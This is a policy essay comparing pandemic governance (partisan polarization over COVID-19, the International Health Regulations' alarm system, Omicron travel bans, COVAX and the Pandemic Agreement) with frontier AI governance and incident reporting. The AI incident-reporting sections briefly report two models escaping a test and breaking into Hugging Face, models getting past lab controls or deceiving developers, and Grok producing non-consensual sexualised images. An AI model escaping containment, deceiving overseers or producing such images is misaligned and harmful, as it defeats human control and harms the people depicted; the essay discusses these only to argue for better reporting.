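The gap opened only once vaccines were available to every adult, and it was largest in counties with low vaccination rates. This timing is strong evidence that vaccination explains much of the gap. But the data do not show who was vaccinated, so differences in health, income or insurance may explain part of it. The gap also came mostly from Ohio, and in Florida it was small and generally not statistically significant. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* similarly found that a consistent link between Americans' politics and their risk of death appeared only after 2020.

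The governor's party seems to have mattered less for deaths. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, a study of American states up to July 2022, found no significant link between the governor's party and the death rate. Five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates had Republican governors. But states that gave Trump a larger share of the 2020 vote had more infections and deaths. Over two and a half years, a two-day delay in March 2020 probably mattered less than whether people got vaccinated.

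### Bolsonaro's speeches

Brazil offers a cleaner test of whether leaders cause such behaviour, because its president, Jair Bolsonaro, sent his strongest signals on known dates. On 15 March 2020 he joined a street demonstration, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On the evening of 24 March, in an address that every television and radio station had to carry, he said that life should return to normal.

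Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021), in *More than Words*, used location data from about 60 million phones to measure the share in each municipality that stayed within 450 metres of home. They compared municipalities where Bolsonaro's 2018 vote was above the state median with others in the same state, before and after the two events. Comparing within states matters because state governments set most of the distancing rules.

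Pro-Bolsonaro municipalities and the others followed similar trends before the events. Afterwards, the share of phones staying near home fell by about 1.1 percentage points in the pro-Bolsonaro municipalities relative to the others, and spending in shops rose there. Bolsonaro's other official addresses, in which he did not attack distancing, had no such effect. This is good evidence that his words changed behaviour, but the change was small compared with the average share staying near home, which was 37%. The method also measures only the difference between the two groups, so part of the effect could come from his opponents staying home more.

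The effect seems to have lasted. *Investigating the 'Bolsonaro effect' on the spread of the Covid-19 pandemic* (Razafindrakoto, Roubaud and colleagues, 2024) found that, up to December 2022, municipalities that favoured Bolsonaro had more COVID-19 deaths, less distancing and lower vaccination. The link with deaths was strongest during waves of infection. The results also suggest lower uptake of other vaccines. The paper cites a study that attributes 57% of Brazil's deaths by the end of 2021 to politics, but that figure rests on a correlation between states, which is too weak to support such a precise estimate.

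Bolsonaro influenced behaviour even where he did not control policy. Governors and mayors imposed distancing rules against his wishes, and he lost more pandemic cases in the Supreme Court than he won. In Brazil and the United States, a leader's signals therefore worked partly by changing how supporters behaved and partly by changing what officials of the same party dared to order.

### Populist governments and deaths

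Bosancianu and colleagues found no link between populist government and COVID-19 deaths in June 2020, after adjusting for a small set of mostly demographic factors. This is some evidence that leaders who dismissed the virus did not cause more deaths. However, the data end before Brazil's worst wave, which came in March 2021 with more than 3,000 deaths a day, and they cover reported deaths, not excess deaths.

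The label "populist" also covers leaders who sent opposite messages about the virus. Hungary's Viktor Orbán, whom political scientists usually count as a populist, closed schools and borders in March 2020 while Bolsonaro was calling the disease a little flu. An average across populist governments would miss an effect that depends on what the leader says about the virus. So the null result is a good reason not to blame populism in general, but it does not contradict the Brazilian studies.

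A survey of individuals is harder to reconcile with them. Mejía-Grueso, Niño-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Association between trust in the incumbent president and COVID-19 preventive behaviors*, asked 8,125 adults in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico how many precautions they had taken in the past week. People who trusted their president took about as many as people who did not (ratio 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.01). Brazilians took about a quarter fewer than Colombians. The ratio for trust pools four countries whose presidents took different positions, so trust could have made Brazilians less careful and Chileans more careful, and these effects could have partly cancelled out. The respondents volunteered for an online panel and may have overstated their precautions.

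### When experts close a debate too early

The Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that politicians were not the only people who made the science partisan. In their account, official plans written before 2020 expressed doubt about the value of long closures, but leading scientists and officials treated closures as settled policy without much new evidence. They also argue that universities and journalists dismissed legitimate critics.

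Macedo and Lee's best-known example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists proposed protecting the old and letting others live normally. Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to colleagues that it needed "a quick and devastating published take down". Macedo and Lee add that before vaccines arrived, Democratic states had no lower death rates than Republican ones, despite keeping stricter rules for longer.

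The results from Florida and Ohio fit that last claim, since excess deaths among Republicans and Democrats were about equal until spring 2021. But a raw comparison of states is weak evidence against the rules, because the virus reached dense, mostly Democratic cities first. *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy* reports that states with Republican governors had lower death rates in the first months and higher ones from the summer of 2020. The timing also limits how much experts can be blamed, because the partisan gap in behaviour had opened seven months before the declaration.

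Macedo and Lee are more convincing when they argue that experts were answering questions science alone could not settle. Whether to close schools depends on how much lost education is acceptable to prevent infections, and epidemiologists have no special authority over that tradeoff. The evidence on school closures was also of low certainty. People who are told that science requires a policy they hate have a reason to distrust science, including the much stronger evidence on vaccines.

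### Two sets of vaccine advice

Since 2025 Americans have received different official advice on vaccines depending on where they live. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In April Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, took over the NIH. In May Kennedy announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed his own.

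States had relied on that committee for decades, whichever party governed them. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own recommendations. The same week Florida's surgeon general, who serves a Republican governor, announced a plan to end every vaccine requirement for schoolchildren. In December Kennedy's committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B dose at birth. In January 2026 the CDC, which had advised vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, cut the number to 11.

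The trials behind these vaccines had not changed, but people who had told sceptics to follow the CDC now had reasons to ignore it, and some of its former critics cited its authority. Politicization had spread from the COVID-19 emergency to routine childhood vaccines, and from voters' opinions to the bodies that produce official advice. Shared evidence could still exist, but the country no longer had a body that both parties accepted to judge it.

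### What each party thinks about AI

AI has not yet divided American voters as vaccines have. Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans and Democrats similarly concerned about AI. Navigator Research found that 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most chose neither or were unsure. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, far more agreement than on other issues.

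Officials were more divided than these voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on what AI would do, but disagreed more about whether government should regulate it. That gap seemed to be narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans surveyed supported regulation.

According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats' views had turned sharply unfavourable while Republicans' had improved. Axios (2026), which published the underlying poll, suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring his party. Democrats also worry more than Republicans about their jobs, so Trump's position may not be the only cause.

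The clearest sign that people are following their party is a Pew survey from February 2026. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, after a change of president, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the federal government's ability to regulate AI. This looks like the Ebola pattern, in which people judge a danger partly by who is in charge of handling it. To show that leaders cause the change, researchers would need to tell a random half of Republicans that Trump opposes a rule, tell the rest nothing, and compare the two groups' support for the rule.

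### The fight over state AI laws

Trump wants AI left alone, as Gold describes, but many Republicans do not share his opposition to state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes the resistance in his party. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's attempt to override the states and pushed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. In Utah the White House told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

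The public cares more about regulation itself than about state laws. ScienceBlog reports a 2026 survey in which 52% wanted the federal government, rather than individual states, to take the lead. A single federal law could satisfy that preference whether it was strict or weak.

Campaign money also crosses party lines. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who oppose strict state rules. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Both groups fund Republicans and Democrats, which probably slows polarization for now because each party has politicians who depend on each group. That would change if one group decided to fund only one party.

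### Where AI stands beside masks

When the CDC recommended masks in April 2020, Trump announced the advice but said he would not wear one himself. By July, Democrats and Republicans were 38 points apart on wearing them. The table shows that gap alongside the partisan gaps on AI, though the comparison is rough because some questions asked what people did and others asked what they thought.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | Source |
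|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wore a mask when out and near others, July 2020 | 48% | 86% | 38 | *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy* |
| Had a COVID-19 vaccination, May 2021 | 57% | 74% | 17 | *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* |
| Opinion of AI became more positive in the past year, 2026 | 44% | 35% | 9 | Axios |
| Worried that AI will cost them work, employed people, 2026 | 32% | 50% | 18 | ScienceBlog |
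| Support a formal government review before release of the most advanced models, June 2026 | 64% | 76% | 12 | Miami Herald |

The last row comes from a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours regulation, as reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The group's wording may have raised support in both parties. Some Republicans may also have backed the idea because Trump had just ordered voluntary reviews. Even so, majorities of both parties wanted a stricter rule than the president's.

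AI is therefore at the start of the stage that masks reached in spring 2020. The president has signalled that he wants little regulation, and voters' views of AI companies have begun to divide by party, but their support for rules has not. His signal is also less clear than it was on masks, because his government has reviewed models and forced one company to withdraw two of them. An incident that voters blame on one party's favoured company could speed up the division. Anthropic has already angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and voters could start to judge its safety warnings by which side they take in that dispute.

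Party cues would affect AI differently from a pandemic because rules on frontier AI bind only a few developers. The cues would act mainly through elections and officials, and their largest effect abroad would be on whether other governments can rely on an American promise. A US treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which in practice requires votes from both parties. A president can join an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can leave it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Governments that expect the same with AI have little reason to restrain their own developers.

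The mechanism applies to frontier AI only if leaders of rival parties take opposing positions on its rules. They have only partly done so in the United States, where the sharpest dispute is between the White House and states, some of them Republican. Because most frontier models are American, other countries have an interest in reaching an agreement that both US parties can support before AI policy becomes a matter of party loyalty.

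## International alarms and the duty to report

In 2020 governments already had a binding agreement on how to warn one another about outbreaks, the International Health Regulations (IHR). The regulations cover 196 states, and the WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after China had kept quiet about the first SARS cases. They rest on a bargain, which *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces back to older health treaties. Under it, a country reports an outbreak early and other countries limit the damage they do to its travel and trade in return, but both sides broke the bargain during the pandemic.

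### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

The current text of the regulations is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), and the main steps were the same in 2020. Hospitals and local offices must notice when more people fall ill or die than expected, and pass the news up at once. National officials then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus and any new type of human flu always go to the WHO. For other events, officials use a decision tool called Annex 2, which asks four questions:

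1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, not when the first patient falls ill, so a country that is slow to notice an outbreak can report it very late without missing the deadline.

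The WHO can also act on news reports or a tip from another government. It then asks the country where the outbreak is suspected to confirm, and that country must reply within 24 hours. In general, the WHO may not pass on what a country has reported until it declares an emergency or confirms that the disease is spreading across borders. This confidentiality makes it less risky for countries to report early.

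The WHO's Director-General can then call an Emergency Committee of outside experts, including one from the affected country. That country may present its case but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee advises, and the Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), even if the country objects. The regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

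A PHEIC comes with temporary recommendations, which the regulations call "non-binding advice". Governments may go further than the WHO recommends, but one that turns away travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot punish it.

### Ten weeks, from Wuhan to the word "pandemic"

Most of the dates in the table come from *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outsiders that the WHO set up at its members' request.

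| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | The WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and China gives details of 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
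| 20 January | Chinese experts say publicly that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee splits |
| 30 January | The WHO declares a PHEIC |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries |

The WHO heard about the outbreak within a day of the Wuhan notices, through a disease-monitoring website, an email from Taiwan and a public bulletin that its Beijing office spotted. None of these was a formal notification from China.

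The committee was slower. By its second day of meetings it knew that China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and that the virus was passing between people. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) quotes the committee's chair, Didier Houssin, saying that half the members wanted to declare an emergency. According to the committee's statement, published by the WHO (2020), several members thought it was too early because a PHEIC is all or nothing. They asked for an intermediate level of alert. A week later, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020), China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them, and the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency.

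The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the split delayed the alarm by eight days. Another 41 days passed between the alarm and 11 March, and most governments did little until March. The Panel calls February 2020 a "lost month" for the whole world, as the British inquiry did for the UK. It says this happened because many governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain.

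An intermediate alert might have gone out on 22 January, but governments that ignored the highest alert are unlikely to have acted on a lower one. An official review of the regulations also found that extra alert levels would not have solved the problem and that countries needed to keep the promises they had already made, according to the World Federation of Public Health Associations' *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

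### Travel limits against the WHO's advice

On 30 January the committee asked governments to find cases early, isolate patients, trace their contacts and promote distancing. It did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade. Many governments did roughly the reverse. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, found that more than 60% of WHO members had adopted some travel measure before the WHO declared the emergency. By the end of 2020, 237 countries and territories had adopted 11,431 of them, and about half of WHO members had at some point closed their borders completely. (These counts include health screening and travel advice, which go much less against the WHO's recommendation than a ban does.)

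Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, describe how this happened in Oman. On 3 February, Seif Al-Abri, the health ministry's head of disease surveillance, told a government committee that the WHO advised against travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

Governments had ignored the same advice before, though fewer of them did so. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, found data on 187 states. Of these, 58 (31%) imposed substantial restrictions, including 43 that barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. None faced a formal penalty under the regulations because the regulations don't contain any.

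The WHO's advice may also have been wrong for some countries. Grépin and colleagues report that the evidence now supports some travel measures, especially quarantine combined with testing, if a country applies them early and to nearly everyone. New Zealand and Taiwan both relied on strict borders and had few deaths in 2020. The clearer breach was that states kept imposing travel bans without giving the public health reasons that the regulations require, according to *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* Giving those reasons would have let other governments see which bans rested on evidence.

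### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a coronavirus variant with a very large number of mutations, which the WHO later named Omicron. They shared its genetic sequence through an international database, and South Africa announced the discovery on 25 November. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* explains that South Africa published what it knew about new variants within days of detecting them, which helped other countries prepare.

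Britain banned flights from southern Africa almost immediately, and many other rich countries followed. *The End of the Beginning?* describes severe losses, particularly in tourism. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing. Dutch officials later found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, which showed that it had already spread elsewhere. According to *Omicron*, the variant accounted for most British infections by the time Britain lifted its ban on 15 December. The WHO's Emergency Committee concluded in January 2022 that the restrictions had failed to limit Omicron's spread (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *IHR Emergency Committee*, 2022).

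A made-up example shows how such bans discourage reporting. Suppose a ban does a country 10 units of harm, and a country that reports a new variant has a 90% chance of facing one. Reporting also brings foreign help worth 1 unit, so the expected loss from reporting is 9 − 1 = 8. If the country keeps quiet and someone else finds the variant, it faces the same expected loss of 9 from a ban, plus 5 from lost trust, for a total of 14. The country is better off reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 8/14, or 57%. Now suppose other governments respond to prompt reports with a ban only 20% of the time, but still impose one 90% of the time when a country is caught hiding a variant. The expected loss from reporting falls to 2 − 1 = 1, and the country is better off reporting if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 1/14, or 7%.

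Fewer penalties for reporting and a better chance of catching those who don't report therefore encourage honesty. In Wuhan the chance of discovery was high because doctors, journalists and foreign officials were all watching.

Nobody can easily measure how many reports the Omicron bans prevented, because a country that successfully hides a variant leaves no record of it. *Data sharing* contrasts the bans on South Africa with the treatment of China, which hid SARS in 2002 and faced no bans. The contrast is overdrawn, because in April 2003 the WHO advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong. Still, South Africa reported within days and faced harsher measures than China, which had hidden its outbreak for months.

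### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

WHO members amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. Annex 2 now specifically names clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is what Wuhan had in December 2019. If a country refuses the WHO's help with a dangerous outbreak, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other governments what it knows. Each country must name an authority to coordinate its duties under the regulations. The amendments also commit the WHO to work for fair access to vaccines and drugs.

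The amendments also create a "pandemic emergency" alarm for a PHEIC that is spreading widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Members placed this level above a PHEIC, although the committee had asked in 2020 for one below it. Recommendations are still non-binding, and governments still face no penalty for banning travel without giving reasons, so a country that reports a new variant, as South Africa did, has little more protection than South Africa had.

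The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. States did not have to ratify them, because changes to the regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. The separate Pandemic Agreement does need ratification (South Centre, 2025).

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, in a joint statement by its secretaries of health and state (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025). A few other countries also rejected them, mostly to protect their sovereignty. Kennedy argued that the WHO could use the amendments to order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this plainly incorrect, and the text of the amendments supports them. *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that the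 WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same objection.

The United States started the reform by proposing amendments to the International Health Regulations in January 2022, under Joe Biden. Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. A state outside the WHO can still take part in the regulations if it notifies its acceptance, but the Trump administration is unlikely to do so, having just rejected the latest version.

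### Who must report an AI incident

Some AI developers now have a legal duty to report incidents, though to a domestic regulator or the EU's, not to an international body.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
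| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

The reporting deadlines are short enough, but the definitions of a reportable incident may leave out the most informative ones. California's act covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. When two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, so the act probably did not require a report. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but one of the models was unreleased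 and may have fallen outside the AI Act.

None of these laws requires the office that receives a report to warn governments on other continents. An outbreak report goes from a hospital to a ministry, then to the WHO and from there to every country, whereas an AI report goes no further than the office that first receives it.

Governments can learn of an AI harm without a formal report and still respond separately. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts it, and India demanded compliance reports. The company then blocked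 such images only where they were illegal.

Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of an incident that crosses borders. That would be useful for incidents inside a laboratory, but it would not have changed much in the Grok case, because the main regulators knew about it within days. They lacked an agreed response, as most governments did in February 2020.

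### The line between Washington and Beijing

The only AI alarm between the United States and China, which make most frontier models, dates from September 2026. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), an opinion piece in Asia Times, reports that the two governments agreed to a formal dialogue on AI around the Trump–Xi summit that month. The United States also proposed a channel through which each side would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. For now the channel is essentially an open line between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

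Yang thinks people are wrong to judge the channel by the Cold War hotline, which linked two governments that controlled their own missiles. AI models spread through markets and across borders, much as a pathogen does. He notes that Chinese models grew from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between February and September 2026. A fault in a widely used model would concern dozens of countries that neither official is expected to call.

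A phone line also comes with no rule for when to use it. Whether an incident affects "national security" is a matter of judgement, and each side can decide that an embarrassing one doesn't. Annex 2 replaced that kind of discretion with four questions and a rule for how many yes answers require a report.

### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies focus mostly on preventing disasters and neglect how to coordinate a response when prevention fails. The policies include triggers for the developer's own action, but nobody knows what other companies or governments would do once a trigger fires, so they would have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to avoid a catastrophe stopped contributing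 when they did not know where the threshold for it lay.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts and test them in exercises. Those who filed good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those who posted a bond would lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic for now and would start within one country or between two.

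Mengesha cites the IHR as a model because they require countries to pass on a warning within a fixed time, though he notes that countries' ability to carry them out lags behind their commitments. Many governments also broke their written promise to justify travel bans during the pandemic. Mengesha concedes that organisations may file plans they do not intend to follow. The bond is therefore the most important part of his proposal, and also the hardest to apply to a government.

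### Do subpoenas punish disclosure?

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026, and by October both were under investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Chatbot subscribers sued both companies, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September.

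The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that the subscribers who sued object to the companies' leaders publicly supporting slower development, and call this an illegal agreement among competitors. The lawsuit may discourage companies from pausing together, but it is a poor parallel to Omicron because it does not penalise reports of incidents.

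The subpoenas are a closer parallel to South Africa's case, since they followed the disclosures and requested information about safety incidents. But a developer is responsible for containing its own test, whereas South Africa did not cause Omicron by finding it. If a regulator never investigated disclosed failures, companies could escape blame simply by disclosing them. The Commission also said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, so the investigation is not limited to the companies that disclosed first.

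The danger is greater for near misses that no outsider sees. Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden it for long. If a model gets past its controls inside a laboratory and harms nobody, the chance of outside discovery may be only a few per cent. In the made-up example, even a 20% chance of punishment would then make silence the better choice.

American aviation has a workable compromise. Since the 1970s, pilots have reported their own mistakes to a system run by NASA rather than the regulator. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. An AI version could waive the fine when a developer reports a near miss on time, and keep full penalties for concealment and recklessness.

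### What an AI alarm would need

An AI alarm would need a severity scale. The World Internet Conference, in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), cites a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count depends partly on news coverage, but no government could treat thousands of events a year as emergencies. The nuclear industry grades events from 0 to 7, so that officials in different countries mean the same thing by a serious accident. For AI, three levels tied to actions might be enough:

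| Level | Example | What it would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model gets past controls inside its developer's own systems | A confidential report to the testing institute at home |
| 2 | A model enters outside systems, or other developers' models probably share the fault | A warning to testing institutes abroad within 24 hours |
| 3 | The developer cannot stop the model, or harm is spreading in several countries | An emergency meeting the same day, and the responses that governments filed beforehand |

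The Hugging Face breach would have been level 2. Each level leads to a particular action, which a PHEIC did not.

The deadline should run from when a developer discovers the incident, not from when it finishes its assessment. The developer could send a short first notice and the details later. California's usual limit of fifteen days is far too long when an agent can attack another company's systems within a single test.

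A convener has to be able to call a meeting without the affected government's permission, as the WHO's Director-General can. The UN's AI panel assesses evidence but cannot call such meetings, and Bessent and He can call meetings only with each other. The Manchester Compact would have developers report incidents, but its guardrails do not include a convener. The international network of testing institutes is the most plausible candidate, though it could fill the role only if China took part.

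A company that reports an AI incident needs limited immunity, like pilots have, and a government that reports one needs a promise that other countries won't respond by blocking all of its country's AI products. Welsh (2022), in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, finds that few international agreements provide for punishing states that break them, so protecting those that report honestly is more realistic than threatening those that don't report. She also wants room for whistleblowers in public health. Whistleblowers matter even more in AI, because a few employees may be the only people who know about an incident.

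The alarm and reporting system in the International Health Regulations would work for frontier AI only if governments agreed in advance what each level of alarm obliges them to do. Otherwise, many will do little after a warning, as happened in February 2020. Governments would also have to ensure that a developer or country that reports promptly fares better than one that stays silent. Neither condition is met yet, and the United States, where most of the reports would have to start, has just left the World Health Organization, which runs the existing alarm system.

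## Trading information for vaccines and access

Countries that report outbreaks early want protection from travel bans and a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from their samples. In early 2007 Indonesia, which then had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, learned that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Few Indonesians could expect to get it, so the government stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework for flu viruses, under which vaccine makers that receive samples through the WHO's network sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in return.

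No such contract covered coronaviruses. When Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 in January 2020, any company could use it without owing anything in return.

### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

The WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and their partners launched COVAX in April 2020 to share COVID-19 vaccines more fairly. Members of this buyers' club would pool their money, order many candidate vaccines at once and divide the doses of those that succeeded, at first until each country had enough for about 20% of its people. COVAX aimed for 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, roughly half of them for developing countries.

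Many of COVAX's early deals were weak commitments. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists 1.07 billion doses from named suppliers. Of these, 500 million from Johnson & Johnson rested on a "memorandum of understanding", and 200 million from Sanofi and GSK on a "statement of intent". Sanofi and GSK's vaccine did not receive European approval until late 2022.

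Richer governments had meanwhile signed advance purchase agreements directly with manufacturers, starting with Britain in May 2020. The buyer pays before anyone knows whether the vaccine works, and gets priority for doses if it does. If five vaccines are in trials and each has a 50% chance of working, a country that orders enough of one for its whole population has a 50% chance of getting no working vaccine. Ordering enough of all five cuts that chance to 1 in 32, but on average the country ends up with two and a half times the working doses it needs. A pool offers the same insurance with far less waste, because members share whatever succeeds. Rich countries joined the pool but also bought separately.

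By December 2021 the G20 countries had bought enough vaccine for twice their population, while the 55 members of the African Union had bought enough for 19% of theirs (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024, *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*). Canada had ordered 4.5 times what its people needed. The EU alone ordered around 2 billion doses between October 2020 and May 2021, as many as COVAX hoped to deliver worldwide in 2021.

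Export limits made the shortage worse. In March 2021, *Public health round-up* in the WHO's Bulletin still reported COVAX on track for 2 billion doses, with close to 150 million of the AstraZeneca vaccine due in the first quarter. Much of that was to come from the Serum Institute of India. Later that month, as infections surged in India, its government stopped most exports. *Addressing Different Needs* reports that India had shipped 66.37 million doses in total by 28 April through COVAX, commercial sales and gifts. African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million COVAX doses they had expected in the first half of the year (*Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*). Italy had also used a new EU export rule in early March to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

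The news site Health Policy Watch reports that COVAX cut its 2021 target to 930 million doses. COVAX delivered 957 million, under a tenth of all doses given worldwide, and contracts reserved a fifth of COVAX's doses for rich countries.

COVAX still did much better than the market alone would have. Its deliveries raised the share of Africans for whom there was enough vaccine from 19% to 36.8%. By October 2023 it had shipped 1.97 billion doses. Gavi (2023), which helped to run the programme, estimates that COVAX had prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries by the end of 2022. More doses would not have solved every problem, because some vaccines needed very cold storage. Pushkaran and colleagues cite a finding that 58% of Nigeria's immunisation centres lacked electricity.

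### A fifth of production, on paper

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to reserve doses before countries start competing for them. Its Article 12 creates the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, under which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and drugs in return. The text that the WHO put before its members places the two sides of this exchange "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its output as it is produced. It would donate at least 10% of its output and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

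Pushkaran and colleagues estimate that 9.72 billion doses had been given worldwide by December 2021. A fifth of that is about 1.9 billion, close to COVAX's original target, and the donated tenth alone would have matched what COVAX delivered that year. The doses would also have arrived when they were most useful.

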